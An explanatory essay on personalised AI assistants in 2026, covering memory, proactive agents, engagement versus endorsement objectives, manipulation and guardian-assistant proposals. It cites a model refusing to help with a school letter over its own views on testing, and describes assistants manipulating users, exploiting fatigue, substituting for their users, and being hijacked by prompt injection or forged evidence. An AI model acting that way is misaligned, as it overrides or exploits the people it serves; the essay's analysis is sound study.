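# Personalised AI assistants and the shaping of their users' behaviour

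## What a personalised assistant is and how it can shape its user

A personalised AI assistant is a computer system that keeps a model of one user and draws on it to advise that person, filter what reaches them, or act for them. Most such assistants in 2026 run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce replies one word at a time, so users can speak or write to them in ordinary language. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, adopts a definition from the philosopher Iason Gabriel and colleagues, in which an AI assistant plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains, and "in line with the user's expectations". Gabriel and colleagues explain that last phrase as avoiding surprise. *The Intercepted Self* restates this as a positive requirement that the user should recognise what the assistant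 did as something they could have done themselves.

To meet that standard, an assistant needs a detailed picture of the user, which also makes the user easier to influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), in MIT's AI Risk Repository, summarises work by Gabriel and colleagues. The risks it lists include assistants that manipulate users to benefit developers or third parties, and assistants that hinder their users' self-actualisation.

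### How developers fit a model to one person

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, w_t, given the words before it, w_<t. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, write this as p(w_t | w_<t). A personalised model in effect computes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i is the individual user, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

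The simplest way to supply U_i is as text. The assistant keeps notes about the user, or a record of past chats, and its software pastes the relevant parts into the prompt, the text the model processes before it replies. If the notes include "works night shifts until March" and the user asks for a meal plan, the assistant can schedule dinner for 7 a.m. Retrieval extends this to a larger store. When the user makes a request, the software searches their mail, calendar, photographs or files and adds what it finds to the prompt. Fine-tuning, unlike these two methods, changes the model itself. The developer continues the model's training on the user's own ratings or writing, which alters the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Nobody can read and delete such a change the way a user can with a note, because it is spread over billions of weights.

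*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), written before public chatbots offered such personalisation, distinguished three things an assistant can adapt to: facts about the user, such as a nut allergy; preferences about style, such as length or formality; and values, meaning the user's ideology or moral outlook. Remembering an allergy raises few objections, while shading answers towards the user's politics raises many, even though the mechanism may be the same.

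Users give a personalised assistant some information explicitly, by stating a preference, uploading a document or rating a reply. The assistant infers the rest from how they write and behave. Kirk and colleagues (2024) expect inference to lead to more profiling and invasion of privacy, and explicit ratings to do more to reinforce existing tastes. Inferences can also be wrong. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a user with hundreds of photographts taken at a golf course. Google's Gemini might assume that he loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. An older person who misses a dose of medicine may have forgotten it, may be confused, may be suffering side effects or may have refused it on purpose, and an assistant cannot tell which from the missed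 dose alone.

### What the assistants of late 2026 store and do unasked

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can view and correct a summary of what it has stored, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources beneath a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original chat or email in place. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process, known as "dreaming", that picks useful information out of a user's chat history. It also reports OpenAI's own scores, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence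 to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* explains that Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, without being asked. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but saving sensitive topics is off by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* rules out saving some items altogether, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

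Google's Gemini can read a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data, but only if the user connects them. Woodward recounts asking it for a tyre size and getting an unrequested suggestion of all-weather tyres, based on photographs of family road trips. Google trains its models on some prompts and replies, but not directly on the inbox or photo library. This training improves the product for everyone, whereas fine-tuning would adapt a model to one person. The companies' pages describe personalisation as working mainly through notes and retrieval. Davies (2026) reported in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* that in November Gemini gained a summary of what it remembers from conversations, which users can amend.

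The larger change of 2026 is that assistants now start work on their own. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Gemini's Daily Brief, which goes through a subscriber's mail and calendar in the background, ranks what it finds by the user's goals and suggests next steps. Google's Spark, an agent that keeps running when the laptop is shut, is meant to ask before it spends money or sends an email. OpenAI launched its equivalent, called dots, in September. In its launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026) ("Introducing dots"), OpenAI promises that a dot will learn its user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (2026), dots carry on between chats and ask for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December OpenAI extended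 them to its Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples: a dot finds that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Meta's Muse is a similar assistant. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, who has tried both Muse and dots, describes assistants that monitor the inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge their user about. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) argues that these unprompted messages will make the products succeed, because they show new users what to ask for and are the key to "keeping them going". The same message can therefore both help users and bring them back, so a company that counts only return visits cannot tell whether the message helped.

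### How a system optimises behaviour

Behavioural optimisation means choosing what a system shows, says or does to raise some measure of how the user acts, attends or feels. It runs as a loop. Suppose Ruth lets an assistant decide, between seven and eleven each evening, which messages and articles reach her phone at once and which wait until morning.

The assistant first observes the hour, Ruth's calendar and what she opened on earlier evenings. It uses this record to predict how she would respond to each waiting item, and it releases the item with the best predicted score. It then measures what she does and adjusts, by rewriting its notes on her or updating weights, so that tomorrow's predictions fit her better. A company can run the same loop across all its customers by testing two versions of an assistant and keeping the one that scores higher, and no one has to intend to change Ruth in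 either case.

What the loop does to her evening depends on the objective, the quantity that a system is trained or instructed to raise. Say that at nine o'clock the assistant can take one of four courses, with the following predictions (the figures are illustrative):

| Course open to the assistant | Minutes Ruth will spend on the phone | Chance of an immediate thumbs-up | Chance that she approves a week later |
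|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a quarrel in the residents' group chat | 25 | 30% | 10% |
| Pass on an article that agrees with her about a planned bypass | 9 | 80% | 35% |
| Pass on her sister's message about their father's care | 6 | 40% | 85% |
| Hold everything until morning | 0 | 50% | 60% |

An assistant scored on engagement, which means time, clicks, messages and return visits, sends Ruth a quarrel. One scored on thumbs-up ratings sends her an article that tells her she is right. One scored on endorsement, which means her approval of the outcome after reflection, delivers a message from her sister, which leads to a conversation that she may not enjoy but will probably be glad she had. All three assistants have the same information about Ruth and differ only in the score they maximise. Better information would improve the predictions of all three scores, and would make the engagement-scored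 assistant better at finding quarrels.

Minutes of use and thumbs ratings are measurable proxies for what somebody really wants, which here is an evening that serves Ruth well. Companies can easily mistake the proxy for the goal. In 2026 OpenAI retired Pulse, a feature that researched topics overnight and presented them in the morning, and moved its functions into scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* reports "strong engagement" with such tasks and takes this as evidence that people value having a dedicated place for them. That may be true, but the quarrel in the residents' chat would also produce strong engagement.

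Endorsement looks like the right target, but it is awkward to use. It too needs a proxy, such as Ruth's answer to a question the following week. If thirty items wait each evening, one weekly answer has to stand for 210 decisions, and it does not show which of them led to it. By then, Ruth has also lived with the assistant's choices for a week. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second and applies to a single item, which helps explain its appeal to designers. Google invites users to steer Daily Brief, the nearest real product to Ruth's filter, in this way. Kirk and colleagues (2024) do not claim that a model adapted to a person will produce results that person would endorse on reflection, least of all when it learns from implicit signals. Ding and colleagues, who want assistants to perceive, model and support a person's condition over years, reject engagement and dependence as measures of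 success and ask for tests of what the person can still understand and decide.

### Influence, persuasion, nudge and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of these terms and covers any effect of an assistant's output on what a person believes, wants or does. If the assistant suggests that Ruth ring her sister and she does so because of the suggestion, it has influenced her. A filter that passes on every message in order of arrival is harder to classify. It isn't meant to favour any message, but Ruth is tired when she reads those sent at half past ten at night, and this affects how she replies, so a wholly neutral filter may not exist.

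Persuasion changes a person's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. The assistant persuades Ruth if it points out that she slept under six hours on each of the last five nights when she read work mail after ten, and shows her the log. A nudge shifts choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Putting the short articles at the top of the list is a nudge, because it offers her no reason and she can still scroll to the long ones. The distinction is less clear if the assistant adds a line above the group chat saying, truthfully, that most of her neighbours have muted it. Ruth may stop to think and treat the line as evidence that the chat is worth little, or she may follow her neighbours without thinking about it.

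Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, including whether manipulation must be intended, which matters a good deal for software. On any definition, an assistant manipulates Ruth if it falsely tells her that her sister is angry to get her to pick up the phone. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion when everything the assistant says is true. Suppose it has six good reasons for Ruth to stop reading and offers the one about her health, because its records show that worry about her health moves her most. She can examine that reason but not why the assistant chose it, and it is open to argument whether this exploits her reasoning or addresses it.

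There is also no sharp line between a nudge and manipulation. A folder for late work messages is clearly a nudge if Ruth asked for it and can open it with a tap. If the assistant holds back the group chat without telling her, the messages are still in the app, so she has formally lost no option, but she cannot choose to read messages she does not know have arrived. If she wrote the rule herself, that counts in the assistant's favour, but much less so if the company changed the rule last week.

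### How an assistant differs from a feed

Social media feeds have run the same loop for years. Kirk and colleagues describe them as optimising the time users spend on a platform to maximise advertising revenue, and warn that providers of personalised models could similarly build a business on dependence. An assistant with that objective would have more ways to influence its user than a feed, which mostly arranges what other people have posted. The assistant writes its own sentences and can respond to an objection with a different reason. When Ruth asks why the article came through and the group chat did not, the assistant has another chance to influence her through its explanation.

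The assistant also acts for its user. Schiller and colleagues describe someone who asks the phone when to leave for the next meeting and so no longer opens their email to find the address. Skipping those steps removes distractions, which helps when attention is scarce, but it also removes some of the decisions during which the person might have noticed an alternative. A human secretary does much the same for an employer, though Schiller and colleagues see a difference in that the secretary has a standpoint and a life apart from the job, while the assistant exists only in relation to its user.

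People also trust the assistant as a helper. They have to trust it with their mail and calendar before it is of much use, and Siegler thinks a single breach of that trust could end a service. Users of a feed know that it carries advertising and strangers' opinions, but they take an assistant's suggestion as advice from something that works for them, so they have less reason to be on guard.

People disagree about whether such a system should be built to steer its user. Advocates want a guardian assistant that knows its user closely and protects that person's attention and decisions from outside influence and from the user's own impulses. Critics answer that even a well-meant assistant would get people so used to a powerful influence over their lives that they would stop questioning it. Others argue that these systems cannot be wise guides because they have no real understanding or moral reasoning,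 and some of them add that, for the same reason, the systems cannot be manipulators.

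## The case for an assistant that guards its user's attention and decisions

Proponents of guardian assistants point to the systems people already use. Most feeds optimise for engagement, and *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking that objective to lower well-being and worse democratic debate. In *AI Companion Piece*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that companies will by default use chatbot personalisation to maximise engagement too, much as they did on social media. If that is right, a person who turns down a guardian assistant still uses systems that steer their attention for someone else's benefit.

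People also make worse decisions than they could, judged by their own standards. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note proposing what it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder", attributes this to scarce attention, the effort of getting an overview of a situation, and pressure that pushes people into choices they don't really value. For example, someone signs a contract without reading the fine print, or a government adopts a policy without working out how it will change incentives. Forethought wants AI tools that help with these problems, and would judge their success by whether people still approve of their decisions later. It accepts that people can approve of decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think that things go better overall when people choose well by their own standards.

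In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) also argues for such an assistant as a form of self-defence. Phone scams had become so common that Branwen's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls, so she deliberately left her voicemail full and screened everything through her daughter. Branwen expects to be in the same position within a few years, as AI-written scams and fabricated news become too good for an unaided reader to detect. Proponents want software that is roughly like the daughter, who knows the great-aunt well, is plainly on her side and deals with callers first.

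### A wrapper around the feed

A 2022 proposal described a narrower version of the idea, a "guardian AI" that would wrap existing recommendation systems and change what they optimise. A user could keep YouTube's mathematics lectures without the popular science videos that lead away from them, or enjoy twenty minutes of Twitter and then get on with the day. Unlike an app blocker, which can only cut the user off, the wrapper was meant to keep what was good about the feed. The proposal left open how to measure a user's flourishing without constantly asking them.

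Researchers have since built such wrappers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own feeds on X by basic human values, and tested whether they could tell the result from X's engagement ranking more often than chance. Kolluri and colleagues gave users many more values to choose from. They collected 145 values from six academic frameworks, kept those that a language model could detect in a single post, and merged the ones that tended to occur together, which left 78. Their browser extension labels each post on X as expressing a value strongly, weakly or not at all, then moves posts up or down according to the values the user has picked. The labels agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time on whether a value was present at all.

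In interviews, twelve people who had used the extension said they liked the control and had become more aware of the values behind their feeds. In an experiment with 257 people, those who had the whole library could express what they wanted more precisely than those limited to one framework. Neither study measured whether people were glad a week later about what they had read. The design also can't account for values that don't show up in individual posts, which limits how well it can guard attention. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop "Diversity of Content" from the library for this reason. Ruth's wish for a quiet evening raises the same problem, because forty posts would be too many even if each one suited her values.

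Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of re-ranking in a much larger field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X a browser extension that intercepted their feeds for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned each person to the platform's normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative, for example, promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another inserted news from credible outlets of differing politics. Across all five, an index of hostility towards the other party fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about a third of a minute on X.

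This result gives the proponents some support, because an outsider's wrapper changed attitudes for months without the platforms' help. But the change was small, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not measurably improve. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms adopted such rankings themselves, partly because the extension could not alter mobile apps. The researchers also chose the aims, and participants did not know which ranking they had. A wrapper can evidently influence people, but whether it does so in the ways they want depends on who chooses its aims.

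Forethought proposes an "aligned recommender" guided by the user's later judgement. It gathers items from many sources, paying for access where necessary, and asks the user to rate some of them a few days afterwards. It combines those ratings with information about what the user is naturally drawn to, which items led to others they found worthwhile, and when they would rather have gone for a walk, along with an occasional longer interview. The user can also tell it that they want to be challenged today or need something light.

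Delayed ratings are scarce, as the arithmetic of Ruth's evening showed. The proposed remedy is to use a few of them to interpret signals that are plentiful. Suppose the recommender asks Ruth about three of the 210 items it handles each week. After a year it has 156 ratings, from which it can estimate

predicted endorsement = E[later rating | what Ruth did at the time],

that is, the rating it should expect given how long she read, whether she finished and whom she sent the item to. It may find that articles she forwards to her sister score well and that anything she opens after half past ten scores badly. It can then apply the estimate to every item, including those it never asks about.

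Predicted endorsement is still a proxy, and a system that always picks the item with the highest prediction will tend to pick items it has overestimated. Forethought therefore proposes balancing several kinds of data against one another. It concedes that people may be poor judges, even afterwards, of which reading did them good, and that a good recommender may need data that only a good recommender could collect. Platforms funded by advertising also have a financial reason to resist an add-on that takes attention away from them. Forethought is betting that users who dislike their feeds enough will pay for something better.

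### Guarding decisions

Three of Forethought's other sketches extend the idea to learning and judgement. One is a tutor that builds a course around the gaps in the user's knowledge. Another compiles a briefing for a user facing a decision, covering who has a stake in it, what happened in similar cases and what remains uncertain. The third is a patient coach that lets the user do most of the talking and asks questions where they might help. The user can call on these three when needed, while the last sketch, which Forethought calls a guardian angel, is always on.

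Suppose that at 10.40 at night Ruth is typing a reply to a neighbour about the bypass. The assistant first takes in the context, including the draft, its recipient, how she gets on with him or her, what she has already promised and her plans for tomorrow. Risk detectors then check the draft for common pitfalls, such as a breach of privacy or damage to a friendship, while other detectors look for signs that she is tired, rushed or upset. Finally, the assistant decides how far to intervene. It can do nothing, show a faint mark that she can expand, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with its reasons. If she has allowed it, it can also alert someone she trusts. With any warning it offers easy alternatives, such as a calmer draft or a delay until morning. Forethought wants the whole system to optimise for what she will later approve of, rather than her impulse at the time.

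Forethought thinks all of this looks achievable, but that users will tolerate a guardian angel only if it is highly reliable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Ruth would regret one message in every thousand, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Over a thousand messages it will raise about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than one warning in fifty is right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half the warnings correct. The graded responses also help, because a faint mark in the margin interrupts Ruth far less than a warning she has to dismiss, and the assistant can keep warnings for the cases where it is most confident.

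This is also why Forethought would begin with narrow products, such as a plug-in that catches angry emails or a check on expensive trades at a finance firm. Mistakes in these settings do enough harm that people may tolerate some false alarms.

Forethought recognises that the design has harmful counterparts, "fallen angels" that constrain or manipulate people's choices and would need much the same parts. A detector that can tell when Ruth is too tired to answer a neighbour sensibly can also tell when she is easiest to sell to, so her protection depends on the objective and on who controls it. The note is less convincing on the charge of paternalism. It suggests that "catching silly mistakes" might be a better frame than "enhancing human judgement", which would make the product easier to accept without changing what it does. A better reply is that the design always lets Ruth send the message.

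### Branwen's Guardian Angel

Branwen wants an assistant that does more than guard its user. A Guardian Angel would be a "digital twin", a model trained to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences and then used on that person's behalf. It would screen every incoming message for attacks and direct other AI agents. The user would act like a company's board, deciding what is worth doing and leaving the rest to the twin.

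Branwen thinks ordinary chatbots can't do this, partly because of how companies train them. A company gives its model a single personality to suit everyone, which reduces the variety the model learned from its original training text. Most memory features only add simple facts, such as the city where the user lives. When a user corrects a mistake, the correction is lost when the session ends or is added to a growing list of instructions. And because the chatbot is built to help whoever is writing to it, a stranger can make it follow instructions hidden in a web page or an email, which is known as prompt injection.

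Companies also have a financial incentive to remove the human supervisor. Someone who checks all the work of ten AI agents limits how much the agents can do, and a company can earn more by running ten thousand without that person. Branwen concludes that AI developers are racing to replace their users, and that anyone who wants AI to amplify them needs a different kind of product.

A developer building such an assistant would start with a model trained for as much diversity as possible, then train it further on the user's emails, chats and past sessions until it could predict what that person would write. Three techniques would then keep the model close to the user.

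The first is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the system learns to maximise it. In the cooperative version, the reward belongs to a person, and the system starts out unsure what it is. R(s, a; v) is how good action a is in situation s for a person with values v. The person knows v, at least well enough to answer questions about particular cases, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over v. The assistant can either take the action with the highest expected R or ask the person a question first.

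An assistant should ask before acting when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from interrupting its user. Suppose that Ruth would lose 50 points, on whatever scale she values things, if the assistant wrongly declined an invitation, and 2 points if it interrupted her with a question. If the assistant is 90% sure she wants to decline, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, so it should ask. At 98% the expected loss is 1 point, so it should go ahead. The rule depends on those percentages being accurate. An assistant that is 98% confident but right only four times in five will skip the question, and Ruth will lose 10 points on average. Branwen would therefore train several versions of the model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt.

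Branwen calls this a forgiving setting because the assistant receives the right answer after every mistake. It resembles DAgger, a method in which a learner acts, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. Theorists can prove limits on the learner's regret, meaning how far it falls short over time of the best imitation of the user that this kind of model can manage. Even that imitation may be poor, so the proof doesn't guarantee a good one.

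The second technique, dynamic evaluation, makes the corrections stick. The model goes on training while it is in use. After each new word w_t, the software changes the weights W by a small step:

W_new = W_old − η ∇[−log p(w_t | w_<t)].

The expression in brackets is large when the model gave the word a low probability. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error, and η sets the size of the step. Each time Ruth writes something the model gave a low probability, the update slightly raises the probability it gives to similar writing. Mixing a small share of older training text into the updates stops the model from losing its general abilities.

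As with any fine-tuning, what the model learns about Ruth is stored in weights that she cannot read. Branwen would keep a chronological log of everything the model has learned from, which allows a developer to retrain it on a newer base model. The log would show Ruth this material, but not what the model learned from it.

Active learning, the third technique, is a way of choosing what to ask the user. Most of what people do each day is predictable, so recording more of it soon stops being informative, and a well-chosen question can bring out something that years of email never would. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, twenty answers would be enough to pick one out of a million, but real questions don't divide the possibilities so neatly. Branwen already uses a version of the method in which a language model reads an essay, drafts many questions for its writer, invents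 several possible answers to each, and then asks the question that looks most interesting. An answer's worth can be measured by how much it changes the model's written profile of the user.

### Principles, price and prototype

Branwen sets out three principles for such a system. Under enhancement, it must amplify its user and never replace them for someone else's benefit. Under mental sovereignty, it must not manipulate, control or guide the user (the "principal") in any way "which does not derive from the principal themselves". Under self-actualisation, it should help users develop their ideals and character, since perfectly copying their half-formed preferences would only keep them where they are.

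Branwen lists engagement among the things an assistant should avoid. Whenever the user has to do something, the assistant has either asked a question it should have known the answer to or failed to handle a piece of work. Interaction should therefore start high and fall towards a few hard, informative questions a day, while the assistant's output holds steady. Feeds, and assistants whose makers count return visits, have the opposite objective. But Branwen does not want the questions to stop entirely, because an assistant that never asks is probably overconfident or no longer working for its user.

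Branwen advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month as of mid-2026. Updating the weights during use makes the model more than three times as expensive to run, because calculating the updates takes about twice as much computation as generating the text. Keeping several versions of the model to measure its uncertainty multiplies the cost again. Branwen expects costs to fall quickly, and sees subscriptions from executives and researchers as a way to start a company whose income comes from the people it serves.

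The target is a hundredfold increase in productivity. Branwen reports writing less than one good piece a month, so this would mean about three a day. An eight-hour day would then leave 160 minutes to read, criticise and spot-check each one. The target is meant to be too large to reach through minor improvements to chatbots, but small enough that a person can still look at everything.

So far, only a plan supports this case. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype called the Gwern Branwen Transformer, an off-the-shelf model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, trained further on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own text. That text includes more than a million chat messages and roughly five million words of website writing. One measure of success is how well the model predicts recent comments that Branwen has held back from training. A more demanding one is whether it can turn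 a single sentence, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good", into an essay that Branwen would publish unchanged. *Guardian Angels* reports no results on either measure.

The choice of subject also favours the project, because few people have left a million chat messages to train on. Branwen reasons that if the method fails on this archive, it will not work for anyone. Even if it succeeds, it may not work for someone like Ruth, who has written mostly emails. Active learning is supposed to make up for the missing data, but how closely a model can imitate a person from so little writing still has to be tested.

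### Personal superintelligence

Meta is the most powerful company to adopt this language. In a letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears would give the AI context. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer essay published in August 2026, Zuckerberg describes an agent that works around the clock on its user's health, career, relationships and finances. It would have a free version, and a private mode in which even Meta could not see the user's information.

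Zuckerberg defines alignment as making agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". As an example of the alternative, he cites another company's model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it objected to standardised testing. He argues that no single AI could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what a good life is. He proposes giving everyone an agent and letting the agents check one another. For example, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

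The courtroom comparison assumes that both sides are always equally well equipped and that a neutral judge is present, but in a fraud usually neither is true. In the Hacker News thread on *Guardian Angels*, a reader asked whether a twin trained on a successful scammer would make a better scammer. Another thought Branwen's principles implied that it would, and that the scammer's targets would also be better protected. Branwen leaves the user's ethics to the user, while Meta reserves "important legal and safety boundaries", so even an agent that shares its user's goals will have some limits set by its maker.

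Meta's other argument is weaker. Zuckerberg reasons that people will not hand their private affairs to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the company will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. By the same reasoning, social media feeds would be aligned with their users, because billions of people use those too. Adoption shows that a product is useful or hard to give up, and advocates of a guardian assistant began from the complaint that people keep using things they wouldn't endorse.

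The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* makes a related point about Meta's record on privacy and attention. The private mode would partly address this, since a company that can't read a user's data has less to exploit. However, an agent can push its user towards more use even if its maker can't read their conversations, and the August essay gives no measure of success that would rule this out. Branwen proposes such a measure, but at a price that would exclude most of the people Meta wants to reach.

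### Would a copy of the user be on the user's side?

A twin that shares a person's values is not necessarily that person's ally, although *Guardian Angels* calls it "by definition, allied with its principal" for that reason. Two people who both want the last seat on a train are rivals because they want the same thing. Many of a person's wants also refer to that person. Suppose Ruth often writes some version of "I want to be the one Dad calls". A model trained to predict her words learns to produce that sentence, and if it then acts on it, it might well arrange to take her father's calls itself. To make the model her ally, the developer has to ensure that "I" means Ruth and not the model, and training it to sound like her does not achieve that. One reader in the Hacker News thread made the same point by joking about a twin that decides its owner is an inefficient version of itself and is getting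 in the way of its best life.

Calling a personalised assistant a "digital twin" makes it easier to overlook the question of whose interests it serves. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace the term to industrial engineering, where it means a computational model that precisely mirrors a physical system, and observe that it lends personalised models an air of scientific credibility. An engine's digital twin has no goals, so engineers have never had to ask that question about it.

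Branwen's best answer comes from the method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, rather than the definition. The reward is the user's, whoever carries out the action, so an assistant that took Ruth's calls would lose points once she made clear that she had wanted to take them. The principle of enhancement forbids such a substitution outright. But *Guardian Angels* combines the cooperative method with imitation, and the two can conflict, because imitation favours whatever Ruth would say in the model's place, even when she would be jealous or lazy. The claim that the assistant is her ally holds only for the cooperative method, which favours whatever serves her.

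A developer could respond by teaching the model Ruth's values but not her personality, so that it works for her without imitating her. This would also suit people who want an assistant with different strengths from their own, or one that sometimes objects. But it would weaken Branwen's argument about security. Branwen argues that an ordinary chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection because it will serve anyone, whereas a model with Ruth's identity would treat a stranger's instruction, such as one to send out her passwords, as Ruth treats a phishing email.

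Branwen offers this as speculation, and an attacker could get around it by supplying false evidence about Ruth instead of giving orders. The evidence might be a forged diary entry or a message suggesting that she has changed her mind about her bank. A model that updates its weights on whatever it reads might absorb the forgery permanently. Branwen would run the system on tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections and move it to stronger base models as they appear. Those measures protect the system and help it keep pace with attackers, but they don't establish which documents about Ruth are true.

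### What "higher quality" leaves out

The twin is also supposed to be better than its user. Branwen says that only the user can judge its work, and imagines the verdict as "that is what I would have said---but better". A developer can check an imitation of Ruth against what she actually wrote, but nobody has a record of what a better Ruth would have written. To train the twin to be better, the developer needs a way to tell improvements that respect her values from ones that quietly replace them, and that is most of what people mean by the alignment problem. If engineers could make a copy of a person more capable while keeping its values intact and its loyalty to the original secure, they would already have solved the hardest part of that problem.

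One reply is that much of the improvement comes from effort. Branwen describes thinking up an educational exercise for children, lacking the patience to carry it out, and prompting chatbots to do it. The chatbots did the work, but the idea and the standard for judging it were still Branwen's. If "better" means what Ruth would have done with another forty hours and no fatigue, her present judgement remains a fair test, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced.

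The reply also depends on her checking what the assistant produces. At three essays a day she can read them all, and her edits show the developer where the model went wrong. The test is much less useful for pension advice, where she may not know for thirty years whether the choice was good, or for a persuasive argument that only an expert could fault. In those cases the assistant has to rely on a prediction of what she would approve, and a system that maximises predicted approval may choose outputs she would approve of only because she can't see what is wrong with them.

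Branwen proposes a model that needs only to imitate one person, with frequent questions, and to keep any drift in that person's values slow and subtle enough not to matter much within a lifetime. Branwen does not claim that this solves alignment in general. When the model is unsure what is good, it asks, and keeps asking if it is still unsure. Branwen thinks this can deliver more than 99% autonomy, but not 100%. That is a reasonable ambition for everyday work, even if it leaves aside what the assistant should do for someone who wants both to gamble and to stop, or whether users would end up like the wearers of the Whispering Earring, a fictional adviser so reliable that they stop thinking for themselves. The questions give less protection against slow drift, because a user whose outlook has shifted along with the assistant's will answer them sincerely and notice nothing wrong.

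These answers work better the more modest the goal, and some of the goals in *Guardian Angels* are ambitious. It imagines people delegating their political participation to their twins, and a "Congress GA" that simulates a debate among hundreds of legislators within minutes. It also suggests that twins of military officials could keep some version of humans "in the loop" as weapons become too fast for people to supervise. When a twin writes essays, a person reads each one before it goes out. An officer's twin, however, would be useful because the officer has no time to check its work. Branwen's safeguard is the hope that the twin will ask few enough questions for the officer to manage, or that the officer can catch up and correct any errors before events have gone too far.

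## The case that such assistants make powerful influence seem normal

Critics can grant that a guardian assistant would work as its designers promise and still object to it. What worries them is normalisation, the process by which people come to accept a kind of influence as ordinary and stop questioning it. If software manages Ruth's evenings well, she gets used to software deciding what reaches her, and she may then accept the same treatment from a company or a government with other aims. No single author makes the whole argument, and the following version is a reconstruction from several:

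1. A personalised assistant has more knowledge of its user, more presence in the user's day and more trust than any earlier adviser. The AI researcher Kate Crawford comes closest to this claim in *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* (2024).
2. Each intervention that the user welcomes makes the next, stronger one easier to accept. Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, a book by a lawyer and a philosopher, describe how this happens.
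3. Whoever controls the assistant can then use it for another objective, and to the user it will look the same. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, supplies most of the grounds.
4. People who are used to the assistant lose the occasions on which they might have objected, and the standard by which they would have judged it. Crawford and Frischmann and Selinger each defend a version of this.

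If all four claims are true, then the better a guardian assistant works, the more easily someone can later use it against the people who rely on it. Whether a company can secretly redirect an assistant depends mostly on how engineers build it. The other claims are empirical claims about how people behave, and much of the evidence for them comes from older technologies.

### More knowledge, presence and trust

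A speed hump is a simple nudge. Drivers can take it fast if they accept the jolt, and it slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. Google Maps also leaves drivers free to ignore it, but after a missed turn it works out a new route from the car's position and the live traffic. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that keeps updating itself from data in this way. A hypernudge adapts to what the individual does and to trends across the whole population, and it sends data back to its owner, who can store them and use them for other purposes. It can also affect millions of people at once, as when Facebook changes its ranking, whereas a speed hump slows one or two cars at a time.

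An assistant built on a language model could strengthen this loop further. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that such a system can use what it infers about someone in one area of life when advising them in another. If Ruth mentions a fear while drafting a letter about her father's care, that fear could shape what the assistant tells her about her savings. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, not as a measured difference between assistants and feeds.

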